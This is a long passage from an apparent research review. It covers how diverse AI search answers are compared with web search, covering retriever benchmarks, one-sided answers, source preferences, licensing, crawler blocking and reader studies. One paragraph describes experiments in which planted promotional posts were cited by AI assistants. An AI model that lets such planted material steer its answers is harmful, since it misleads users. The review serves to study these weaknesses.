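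The score for a topic is the Hill-Shannon diversity of its claims, after software has grouped those that mean the same thing. Two claims go in the same group only if each follows from the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "The Berlin Wall came down in 1989" would be grouped together, but "The Berlin Wall fell in the 1980s" would not join them, because it doesn't imply that the year was 1989.

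For comparison, the researchers searched Google for the name of each topic and put the text of up to 40 top pages through the same process. Search averaged 3,110 on the diversity measure, about 19% more than GPT-5, the most diverse model, which averaged 2,621.

Search's lead over the models is a minimum estimate, because the search sample was often less complete than the models' samples. Each model also got 200 differently worded prompts, while Google got a single query, such as "democracy". Someone who searched for the topic in 200 ways would probably have found far more claims, although some of the extra ones might have been false.

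The comparison measures what the public as a whole could find by each route, but few people read 40 pages or 200 answers about one topic, so a single visit may look different. Kirsten and colleagues tested something closer to a single visit. They compared one AI answer with the titles and snippets of Google's top ten results and found similar coverage of a question's main concepts. Google's first five results usually reached that level. Search did better on the queries where the systems agreed least, many of which were ambiguous or incomplete, such as "when did Queen Elizabeth". Median coverage on these queries was 67% for Google's results, 55% for AI Overviews and 48% for GPT-4o with optional search.

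The two studies are compatible because a concept is much broader than a claim. For example, an answer about liver tests can cover the concept that some medicines raise ALT without naming any of the dozen drugs a full web page might list.

### What widens an answer

The diversity of claims in language models' answers has risen over the past three years. In Wright and colleagues' data, newer models scored higher than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest jumps for Google's Gemma 3 and for GPT-5. This is evidence against the common view that language models are stuck at a low level of diversity. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and if the trend continued, a current model may have reached the score for search. That score is a minimum estimate of search's diversity, so a model that reached it could still be less diverse than search.

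Retrieval also made the answers more diverse. On average, models scored about 940 from memory and 1,600 with retrieved text, which closed roughly 30% of the gap to search. Part of the remaining gap comes from the design of the test, which gave the models at most 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) per prompt from the top 20 pages but scored search on the full text of up to 40. An assistant that reads more pages, or runs several searches for one question, could do better.

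Retrieval helped most for general subjects and for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It also helped more for countries whose topics had more diverse search results (a correlation of 0.73). If the same holds within a topic, a rule that narrows the range of pages retrieved will also narrow the range of claims in the answer.

Wright and colleagues also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones for five of eight countries, and did not reflect the local-language articles significantly more for any country. All the prompts were in English, so people who ask in a local language may get a different mix.

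Larger models made less diverse claims. The estimated diversity score was about 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium-sized ones and 720 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. A provider that moves to a larger model for accuracy may lose some diversity in its answers.

Models can also produce more variety than they do by default. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked ten times to write about a well-known member of a profession, the models named an average of 1.9 to 4 different people, depending on the model. Asking for alternatives raised the number for every model tested, but some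 also gave wrong names. For Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid.

### Fewer claims, but which ones?

An answer can contain fewer claims without containing fewer viewpoints. Suppose a long answer about ALT contains 12 claims. One gives the usual upper limit, one reports that some specialists consider this limit too high, and the other ten are background, such as the enzyme's older name and how a nurse takes the blood sample. The table compares this answer with two shorter versions.

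| Answer | Claims | Positions on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 12 | 2 |
| Without the background | 2 | 2 |
| Without the specialists' objection | 11 | 1 |

Dropping the background removes 83% of the claims but keeps both positions, whereas dropping the objection removes only 8% of the claims but one of the two positions. The size of a fall in claim diversity therefore does not show whether viewpoints have been lost.

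Wright and colleagues' scores are in the thousands, while people rarely hold more than a handful of distinct positions on a question. The gap of 489 between GPT-5 and search could therefore consist entirely of dates, names and minor details. Some loss of viewpoints is plausible, because minority positions tend to be rare and rare claims are the easiest to lose, but only tests that check for the positions themselves can establish it.

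### Do the top results contain every position?

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) introduces BERDS, a benchmark that tests whether retrieved passages cover the different perspectives on a question. It has 3,208 disputed questions from surveys and debate sites, such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", each with a list of perspectives, usually one for and one against. A retriever, the software that finds documents for a question, passes only if its top five passages together include every perspective on the list. Five excellent passages that all support "yes" would therefore fail, but replacing one of them with a passage that supports "no" would be enough to pass.

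The table gives the results for NV-Embed-v2, the best retriever. The last column shows how often the other retrievers' top 100 passages together covered every perspective.

| Collection searched | Top-five passages with any listed perspective | Questions with every perspective in the top five | Questions with every perspective in the pooled top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 36.2% | 17.9% | 62.7% |
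| Sphere, a snapshot of the web | 67.2% | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Pages from a Google search | 61.2% | 35.4% | 81.0% |

Even in the best case, the top five passages missed at least one perspective for about 60% of questions. Passages with the missing perspective were usually available on the web but ranked further down the lists.

The test is strict because the retriever must fit a whole debate into five 100-word passages, while many assistants read far more. A language model judged which perspectives each passage contained, and it agreed with human judges about 88% of the time. These results are for research software from 2024 and earlier, not for Google's or OpenAI's current systems.

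Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the same problem in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG*. They limited several selection methods to 1,024 tokens and calculated how many viewpoints the best possible selection could include. For a question about how people perceive corruption in institutions, a standard method that favours varied passages found three of the four viewpoints. It left out people who saw no corruption, although passages for all four viewpoints would have fitted within the limit. Varied wording is a poor guide to varied viewpoints because two passages can express the same view in different words or opposite views in nearly the same words.

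Duan and colleagues' method included 94.6% of the viewpoints in one collection. That is far above the BERDS scores, but the collection averaged only nine candidate passages per question. The measure also gives partial credit for finding some of the viewpoints, while BERDS requires all of them.

### Retrievers that favour agreement

When the retrievers in BERDS found only one side of a question, it was usually the supporting side. That could reflect what people publish. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Relevance*, ruled this out by using a collection with equal numbers of supporting and opposing claims. They gave six retrievers statements, such as one in favour of military recruitment in schools, without asking for supporting or opposing claims. Supporting claims made up about 55% to 66% of the relevant results, depending on the retriever.

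This is probably because retrievers of this kind select text that resembles the query, and a claim that supports a statement often resembles it more than one that opposes it. Chen and Choi found that when they replaced a question with a statement of one side's position, such as "ChatGPT will do more harm than good", the results moved towards that side with nearly every retriever.

Resemblance to the query does not fully explain which sources retrievers favor. Zhao and colleagues also searched a collection of news articles with equal numbers from left-wing, right-wing and centrist outlets. Right-wing articles made up 38% to 44% of the relevant results for five retrievers and 67% for the sixth, compared with an even share of a third. Audits of real search engines have more often found a lean to the left, so the biases of research retrievers are a poor guide to what Google shows.

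The same caution applies to the preference for supporting documents. Gezici and colleagues found no significant lean for or against the proposition when they tested Google and Bing on controversial topics. Commercial search engines use links, reputation and other signals besides similarity. But the preference could still affect which passages an assistant picks from the pages it has retrieved.

AI systems answer yes much more often than no. When Kirsten and colleagues asked five systems yes-or-no questions in 2025, 55% of the answers were affirmative and 19% were negative. This is only weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the correct answer to most of the questions may have been yes.

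### One-sided answers

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for missing viewpoints in AI answers. In August 2025 the researchers put 168 debate questions to nine public AI systems. A language model labelled each statement in an answer as for, against or neutral. The researchers called an answer one-sided unless it had at least one statement for and one against.

The table covers six of the systems. "Deep research" is a mode in which the software searches repeatedly and writes a long report. The averages for statements and sources also include 135 questions that were not about debates.

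| System | One-sided answers | Statements per answer | Sources per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 141.6 | 18.3 |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 30.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 34.9 | 13.5 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 23.9 | 33.2 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 36.7 | 3.6 |

Answers that were long or listed many sources were often still one-sided. GPT-5's deep research reports averaged more than 140 statements, but over half of its answers to debate questions had no statements supporting one of the sides. Gemini listed more sources than GPT-5 and was one-sided more often. Perplexity's ordinary search mode was one-sided on more than 83% of the questions and nearly always sounded very confident.

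These rates probably overstate how often assistants leave out one side of a debate when the question is neutral. The researchers worded the questions to imply an answer, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A list of reasons answers that question directly, even if a better answer would also challenge the premise. The definition also counts an answer as one-sided if it takes neither side, which may have inflated the figure for Copilot, where only 13% of statements were relevant to the question. The audit did not include ordinary search, so it cannot show whether ten links for the same leading question would have been more balanced.

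Grossman and colleagues used 1,000 debate questions with more neutral wording, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. Among the answers they analysed, 33.4% of AI Overviews and 5.6% of Gemini's responses opened with a yes or a no. Some of these answers may have given the opposing case further down, so the figures don't measure how many were one-sided. Still, Google's two products handled the same questions very differently, even though Google builds both on Gemini models. Many people read only the start of an overview, so a yes or no there could matter more than a balanced paragraph below it.

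#### Many voices on one site

Viewpoints can also disappear when every source is on the same site. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that writes answers from Reddit discussions. They asked it 10,000 questions from 20 advice and support communities, three times each, and compared the comments it used with the rest of the discussions.

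Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was more likely to use formal comments that told people what to do, and less likely to use accounts of personal experience. When it did use personal experiences, "I" and similar language became much rarer in the final text. A comment such as "I stopped taking it after a month and felt worse" may become a general warning about stopping early, so the reader can no longer tell that it rests on one person's experience.

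Goyal and colleagues did not count the positions in each discussion, so the audit does not establish how many were lost. Popular comments may also be better. But votes on Reddit depend partly on which comments people saw first, so a system that relies on votes will also favor those comments.

### Could the range keep shrinking?

Some researchers worry about a longer process called knowledge collapse. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition of it as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. AI answers are easier to get than information from a library, so more people come to rely on them. If the answers repeat the most common claims, those claims spread, and rarer ones become harder to find. AI-written pages can then become material for later models and answers.

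The rise in claim diversity that Wright and colleagues found counts against the idea that each generation of models must be narrower than the last. But people can still end up with a narrower range of claims while models improve. Someone who switches from search, which scored 3,110, to GPT-5, which scored 2,621, is using a less diverse source, even though GPT-5 is more diverse than the models before it. The benefit of retrieval could also fade if AI-written text fills the pages that assistants retrieve.

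Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested part of this process on a small scale. They divided a fixed amount of text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small language model. The trained models then wrote new text, which the researchers mixed and used for the next round of training. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and the ideal number of models grew as the rounds continued.

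This suggests that having several different models is safer than having a single dominant one. However, Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted human-written text, not how many claims or viewpoints they produced. Their main experiment also replaced all the human text with AI text after the first round, which is much more extreme than what happens on the web. Mixing in 10% original text in each round slowed the decline.

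*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical model of knowledge collapse and concludes that the risk is real but conditional. In that model, AI does harm by replacing the human effort that produces shared knowledge. The result depends on how much people reduce that effort when AI is available, which the model's creators did not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which is very hard to defend now that AI systems have proved major open problems in mathematics.

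## How much of the narrowing comes from ranking for safety?

AI answers link to forums less than ordinary search does, and they often leave out one side of a debate. Providers say that they favour authoritative sources, above all on health, money and elections. This policy could narrow the range of sources and positions, but so could at least seven other causes. If the policy is responsible, switching off the safety weights and changing nothing else should bring back more kinds of site and more positions. No published test on a real assistant has done this.

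| Other cause | How it narrows the range | Sign that would set it apart from safety ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer places | An answer has room for only a few pages or passages | Range recovers when the model receives more pages |
| Search index | Some pages are missing or hard to find | Range varies with the language and the index |
| The model's own preference | The model relies on institutions more than on individuals | Persists when the ranking ignores trust |
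| Popularity | Well-known sites rank higher | Popular sites gain whatever their quality |
| Licensing deals | Publishers with a contract appear more | They gain only on their partner's product |
| Crawler blocking | Publishers keep AI companies out | Reputable sites disappear |
| Pages written to be cited | Marketers fill the places | Promotional pages gain |

### Limited space and a limited index

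An AI search system can leave out a viewpoint for lack of space, even without using a trust score. Duan and colleagues give the example of a set of passages that all come from voters. Each passage may be accurate and relevant, but together they represent only one viewpoint. The methods the researchers compared choose passages for relevance, variety or predicted usefulness rather than trust, and they still left out viewpoints.

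Limited space explains why AI assistants show few links better than it explains the mix of sites they link to. If an assistant picked four links at random from a page of ten, forums would on average keep the same share of the links. Their share actually falls sharply, so something besides limited space must be reducing it.

Part of that selection happens during retrieval. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) combined 90 days of AI answers in two markets with a replay of the assistants' searches. Page features explained little of the repeatable variation in citations, while the assistant's retrieval explained much more. ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned, and those searches ranked pages differently from Google and Bing. If ChatGPT draws on scraped Google results, as one outside analysis suggested, OpenAI's software apparently reorders them.

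Sources are selected a second time when the model writes its answer, because it cites only some of the retrieved pages. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that a page's position in the retrieved list predicts whether ChatGPT cites it, but only weakly. The paper measured this with AUC, the probability that a cited page ranked above an uncited one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.561 for one model and 0.623 for a newer one. Beyond position 15, the older model still cited 24% of pages and the newer one 19%.

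Outsiders usually see only the final citations, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating these as a complete record of what the system retrieved. If the liver specialist's article is missing from an answer, it may not be in the index, a trust score may have lowered its rank, or the model may have read it but cited something else.

The index can also narrow the range by language. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions in six languages, based on same-day BBC reporting. When the questions were in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The researchers suspect poor indexing of Hindi pages and weak matching of Hindi names. This case shows that a plausible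 technical fault can look like a preference for established sources, but it does not rule out safety ranking, because an authority score that rates English Wikipedia above Hindi newspapers could have a similar effect.

### Models that favour institutions

The model itself may favour official sources among the pages it receives. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

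The researchers used invented people, buildings, events and other entities to keep the models from relying on facts from their training data. For each test they took two tables that differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth, and asked the model which value was correct. They made 7,440 such pairs and presented each in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media accounts.

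The score is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the fact in table A. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a birth year of 1961 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% when a civil registry supplies that year and a social media account supplies the other year, the preference for the registry is 12 percentage points.

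Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual source. All 13 also tended to favor the newspaper with the higher circulation and the account with more followers. The sources were fictional, so familiarity with real outlets such as the New York Times cannot explain this tendency to favor popular sources. The order was largely the same when the models could reply that the question had no answer, although most seldom did so.

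An assistant could favour a hospital's page over a specialist's blog even if its ranking software gave both the same weight. Removing the trust score would leave this preference in place.

#### Repeating the weaker source

The models stopped preferring the government source when a competing claim was repeated. When two social media accounts gave the same fact in two separate tables, every model sided with them against a single government source, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. When the researchers put both account names above one table, so that the fact had the same support but appeared only once, the shift was 6.2 points and the models still sided with the government source. When one account's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points.

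The models were thus responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources behind it. Instructing them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original order. Extra training worked better on one small model, Gemma-3-4B. In tests comparing government information with unattributed information, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference.

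Repetition can narrow an answer without any safety rule. If ten hospital pages copy one guideline, a model may follow it because the text is repeated. But copied forum posts could equally outweigh an official page, so the model's preference for institutions is a poor substitute for a safety filter. In Gemma-3-4B, the preference for government over social media was only 3.4 points before repetition, while repetition moved the result by 33.2 points.

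The tests used short English tables with two equally plausible facts, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. A commercial assistant that reads whole articles may behave differently. Schuster and colleagues also tested only models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. They attribute the preferences to human judgements of credibility in the training data, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of web text from the effect of what developers added later. If a provider trains its model to trust institutions, that is also safety weighting, and it would continue after the provider switched off the weights in its ranking.

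### Independent reviews over brands' own pages

Real citations also lean towards third parties on topics where safety is hardly an issue. In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Google with a version of GPT-4o that searches the web, using requests such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". For cars in the United States, independent media made up 45.1% of Google's results and 81.9% of GPT-4o's citations. Manufacturers' own sites made up 39.5% and 18.1% respectively, and social media made up 15.4% and 0%. For software, the share from independent media was 45.4% for Google and 72.7% for GPT-4o.

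Relevance is a simpler explanation than safety ranking for the preference for sites that the researchers call authoritative. A magazine's list of the ten best cars answers the request, while a carmaker's site covers only its own models. The "independent" category includes any review or comparison site, whether or not it is accurate. Relevance does not explain the near absence of social media as well, because people do compare cars on forums. But the extra weight that providers promise for health or elections cannot explain a pattern this strong for cars and software.

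### Nine changes to Google's ranking

A better way to isolate the effect of ranking is to study what happens when it changes. In *Do Search Engines Increase Concentration in Media Markets?*, Calzada, Duch-Brown and Gil (2023) studied nine "core updates", which are broad revisions of Google's search ranking, between 2018 and 2020. They tracked daily visits to 606 news outlets in 15 European countries. The updates form a natural experiment because their timing was unrelated to what any one outlet did.

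Overall, the updates reduced the number of searches for which news outlets appeared in Google's top ten. The three largest updates, in August 2018, June 2019 and May 2020, lowered the concentration of search visits by 1% on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. That is equivalent to going from ten equal outlets to about 10.1.

Calzada and colleagues conclude that the other six updates offset this 1% fall. Their paper gives the rise from those updates as 0.8% in the introduction but 0.08% in the results, and only the larger figure would offset most of the fall. Either way, the average effect on concentration was small.

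The average hides differences between countries. The large updates lowered concentration in Finland, Germany and Greece but raised it in Portugal, and the smaller ones raised it in Finland and the Netherlands. In Spain, where the researchers had monthly data for individual search terms, the large updates raised concentration by 6.6% for terms for which one of the outlets had ever ranked in the top ten, and lowered it by 9.1% for the other terms. Outlets get most of their search visits from the first group, so concentration can rise where most people click even when the average across all terms falls.

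Core updates are only a rough stand-in for safety weighting. Google says they serve both relevance and authority, but does not disclose what each one changed. An update might raise the trust a site needs to rank well, improve how the software processes language, or reduce the weight of links. Some of these changes could increase concentration while others reduce it. If the updates had mainly rewarded authority, outlets with strong reputations should have lost less. Calzada and colleagues measured reputation with two commercial scores based on links and found no such difference, but those scores may differ from Google's own measure of trust.

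The study also measured visits, which depend on what people click as well as what Google shows. It left out outlets with fewer than about 5,000 visits a day, so it could have missed the effect of a rule that removed very small sites. The study is good evidence that Google's broad ranking changes in those years did not steadily concentrate news traffic, but weak evidence about the effect of a trust score in an AI assistant.

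### Contracts and closed doors

Some well-regarded outlets are missing for legal reasons. Suzgun and colleagues based every question on a BBC article, so the BBC was a suitable source for each one. Grok cited it in 28.5% of answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. GPT-5 and Claude still answered 85% and 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, mostly from other outlets. A preference for trustworthy sources should have raised the BBC's share. The researchers point instead to the BBC's restrictions on AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and to differences in how far companies respect those restrictions.

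Google's products differ in the same way. IPPR found that AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries, while Gemini did not use it at all. Google's view of the BBC's reliability can hardly explain a gap between two Google products. AI Overviews draw on the ordinary search index, which the BBC has good reason to stay in. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI's explanation for ChatGPT, which is that it respects the choice of publishers "like BBC News" that do not want their content in its answers.

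Many news publishers block AI crawlers. Sites usually ask crawlers to stay out through a robots.txt file, which a crawler can ignore. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. That figure overstates the effect on search, because some of these crawlers collect training data, and a publisher can block those while admitting the ones that fetch pages for answers. In a sample of websites of all kinds, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.5% blocked the crawler ChatGPT uses to open pages for a user, and 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Some news sites admitted only the AI company they had a licence with.

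Blocking can also make the remaining sources worse. Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). Of 13 very popular misinformation sites with a robots.txt file, nine fully blocked no AI crawlers. Safety ranking and blocking can both reduce the number of outlets in an answer, but safety ranking should raise the outlets' average reputation, while blocking tends to lower it.

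#### Do licensing deals buy citations?

The best figures come from marketing firms that sell help with getting seen in AI answers or the press. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 deals between AI companies and publishers. On ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal. Publishers that had signed with Google or Perplexity had no such advantage on those companies' products.

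Licensed publishers tend to be large, so popularity could explain the difference. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that seven of the ten most-cited news sites in its data were OpenAI partners. But publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed ones on ChatGPT, compared with 45% more on other platforms. If their size and style account for the 45%, they still receive about 46% more citations per page on ChatGPT than those factors would predict (2.12 ÷ 1.45 = 1.46).

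That remainder may be the effect of the deals, although OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe their findings as association, not causation. OpenAI may have signed with publishers that already suited its search system. The comparison also covers only pages with at least one citation, so it doesn't show whether a deal helps a page get its first citation.

A news outlet evidently does not need a deal with an AI company to be one of its leading sources. The Guardian, which has a contract with OpenAI, was the top source in ChatGPT in the IPPR test, but it also appeared in 53% of Gemini's answers. By BuzzStream's count in March 2026, the only news organisation confirmed to have such a contract with Google was the Associated Press, which did not appear in Gemini's results.

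Licensing can strongly affect which news sources are cited but explain little of the overall range of sources. Publishers with OpenAI deals received 22.8% of ChatGPT's news citations, but news made up only 8.3% of all its citations, so these publishers received about 1.9% of the total. Local reporting could be affected more seriously. Press Gazette quotes IPPR's warning that deals could lock out smaller and local outlets, which are less likely to get them.

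### One in six pages written by AI

*Synthetic Sources?* found many pages of unknown quality among those cited by AI search tools, but a strong safety filter should leave few, especially on important subjects. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could read 19,154 of the cited pages. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, labelled about 16% of these as AI-generated.

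The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. It was higher for health questions than for questions about politics or the environment, even though providers promise particular care with health.

Nearly all of the AI-generated pages were on rarely cited sites. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but had only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Government sites, including the PubMed Central archive, received a third of the citations within that top group. Of all the sites cited, 59.1% appeared only once. This looks like a preference for official sources among the most-cited sites, with little filtering of the rest.

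The true share of AI-written pages may be higher than 16%. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human texts in a test, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. AI-written text can be accurate, and some of the flagged pages were on government or United Nations sites, so the audit is strong evidence against a filter that admits only well-established sites but weaker evidence against one that removes false claims. The audit also had no ordinary search results for comparison.

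Pages written to attract citations also get through. In controlled experiments, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* placed material on platforms that assistants often cite and that accept posts from ordinary accounts. Assistants cited some of this material and used it in the text of their answers. A single purchase from a marketing provider suggested that companies may already sell this as a service. Such pages can increase the number of sites cited without adding new viewpoints, or crowd out other sources if many promote the same product.

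The filtering may be stricter for news. Yang found that AI search systems rarely cited low-credibility news outlets, but news is a small part of what they cite.

### What safety ranking can explain today

The clearest effects come from rules that providers have announced. When Google withholds an overview, or OpenAI takes polling-place information from an official supplier, the safety policy directly determines what people see. These rules remove few legitimate viewpoints. Google's 2024 decision to limit user-generated content in overviews that could mislead is more likely to exclude them, and it is consistent with the low share of forums in AI Overviews. It cannot explain low forum shares across AI search, because GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, cited forums even less.

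Beyond these cases, safety ranking probably adds to the prominence of official sites on health and voting. It is a poor explanation for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT, the preference for car reviews over carmakers, or the large differences between assistants. The evidence does not show what percentage of the narrowing comes from safety ranking. An audit of citations alone cannot determine this, because several of these causes produce the same pattern of citations.

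### The missing experiment

To measure the effect, researchers would need to keep everything else fixed and change only the safety weights:

1. Save one copy of a search index, so that every run has the same pages available.
2. Use one model, with the same instructions, the same searches and the same number of passages.
3. Choose settled questions, such as whether lemons cure cancer, and contested ones, such as whether the usual ALT limit is too high. For the contested questions, list the positions before seeing any results.
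4. Answer each question several times with the safety weights on and several times with them off.
5. Repeat the test with the same weights assigned to sources at random. Any reranking changes the list, and this shows how much of the change has nothing to do with trust.

The main result for the settled questions would be the share of answers that contain a false claim. For the contested questions, it would be how many of the listed positions appear in the retrieved passages and how many appear in the final answer. Counting at both stages would show whether the ranking or the model had dropped a position.

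Suppose each contested question has two positions, and answers include an average of 1.7 with the safety weights off, 1.3 with them on and 1.6 with random weights. The safety weights then lower the average by 0.4, of which reshuffling alone could account for 0.1. If hiding source names raised the average from 1.7 to 1.8 with the weights off, the model's own preference for certain sources would have lowered it by another 0.1.

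Tests also need to vary the number of passages the model receives. If the safety weights remove a position when the model receives five passages but not when it receives 30, safety ranking and limited space cause the loss together, and it can't be divided between them.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon came close to measuring this when they compared rankings of 120 health documents with and without source weights, but they counted relevant and planted documents, not the different positions the documents took. Outside researchers could run the full experiment with an open-weight model, published source weights and the disputed questions in BERDS. To get a result for ChatGPT or AI Overviews, OpenAI or Google would have to switch off its own source weights in a private test on a saved index.

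## What do AI answers do to the range of information people take in?

The range of information people take in depends on what an AI system shows them, but also on what they ask, what they open and whether they keep searching. For example, a viewpoint missing from an AI answer makes no difference to someone who would never have opened the page that contained it. Audits record only what a system shows, so only studies of people can measure the range of information they take in.

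### Few people open the cited pages

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to these pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

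Google called the methodology flawed and the queries unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The comparison does have a weakness, because summaries appeared for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of those with one or two words, and people who type long questions may need fewer clicks anyway. Pew Research Center also reconstructed the pages by rerunning the searches in April, and recorded only the first three links in each summary. These problems matter more for the drop in clicks from 15% to 8% than for the finding that 1% of visits included a click on a cited source. Even if the true figure were 3%, 97% of visits would include no such click.

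A later survey supports this. Arc XP's *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026), a press release from a company that sells AI search tools to publishers, quotes the Reuters Institute's 2026 report on news habits. In the survey, 4% of chatbot users said they always or often click through to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search.

Most people therefore get little from an answer beyond its text, and the median summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. Suppose an overview cites the specialist who disputes the ALT limit, but its text gives only the usual limit. An audit of citations would count the specialist's site, but almost nobody would read the specialist's argument.

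Citations can still affect people who never open them. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which reference links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. A long list of sites could therefore make a one-sided answer more convincing.

### More in common, and more variety

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website from 1 October to 7 November 2024. It included 37,561 readers, counted by browser cookie. The newspaper randomly assigned readers to a group when they first searched the site. One group of 26,639 saw the usual list of articles, while the other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

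The researchers used software to sort the archive into 58 topics, such as immigration, cooking and severe storms. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of consumption, divided among its topics. An article that was 60% about politics and 40% about economics added 0.6 to politics and 0.4 to economics. Each AI answer that appeared on the screen also counted as one unit, whether or not the reader looked at it, and its topic shares were the average of those in the articles it cited.

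Lee and colleagues then defined "shared" topics as the 14 that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

| Average units per reader | Without AI answers | With AI answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 shared topics | 0.676 | 1.144 | +69% |
| 44 other topics | 0.687 | 1.339 | +95% |
| All topics | 1.363 | 2.483 | +82% |
| Shared topics as a percentage of the total | 49.6% | 46.1% | −3.5 points |

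Readers had more in common because they read more about the shared topics, but their reading on other topics grew faster, so the shared topics made up a smaller share of the total. For example, if someone goes from reading two articles, one of them about the election, to reading five, two of them about the election, they read more about the election even though its share of their reading falls from 50% to 40%.

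Other measures also show a wider spread. The effective number of topics per reader (the Hill-Shannon diversity) rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and for each group as a whole it rose from 44.4 to 46.4. The ten most popular topics' share of the average reader's consumption fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. This is the opposite of a filter bubble. Audits of ordinary search had also mostly failed to find filter bubbles.

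#### Is an answer worth an article?

Nearly all of the increase in shared topics depends on counting displayed answers as reading. If only opened articles count, consumption of shared topics rose by about 1%, from 0.676 to 0.685, and the effective number of topics per reader barely changed (4.58 to 4.61). The shift towards less popular topics depends less on this choice, since the ten most popular topics' share of opened articles still fell from 40.7% to 38.1%.

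Each answer also counted as one unit, the same as an article, although the published totals imply that the average answer had fewer than 100 words and the average article about 1,200. Readers with AI answers had 82% more units in front of them but only 14% more words. When Lee and colleagues counted an answer as half an article, the increase in shared topics dropped from 69% to 35%.

AI answers should still be counted as part of the information people take in. Readers who had them spent more time on search pages for each search (74 seconds, up from 60), so many of them probably read the answers. The true increase in shared information is between 1% and 69%, depending on how much a reader gets from a short summary.

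Counting AI answers as consumption also affects how similar readers appear. The average similarity between two readers' topics rose 2.7-fold, but a pair scored zero if either reader had no measured consumption. The share of readers with some consumption rose from 60% to 89%, mainly because an answer appeared without a click, and this alone would raise the average about 2.2-fold. Among pairs in which both readers had consumed something, similarity rose or fell depending on how the researchers assigned topics.

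#### More searches, one newspaper

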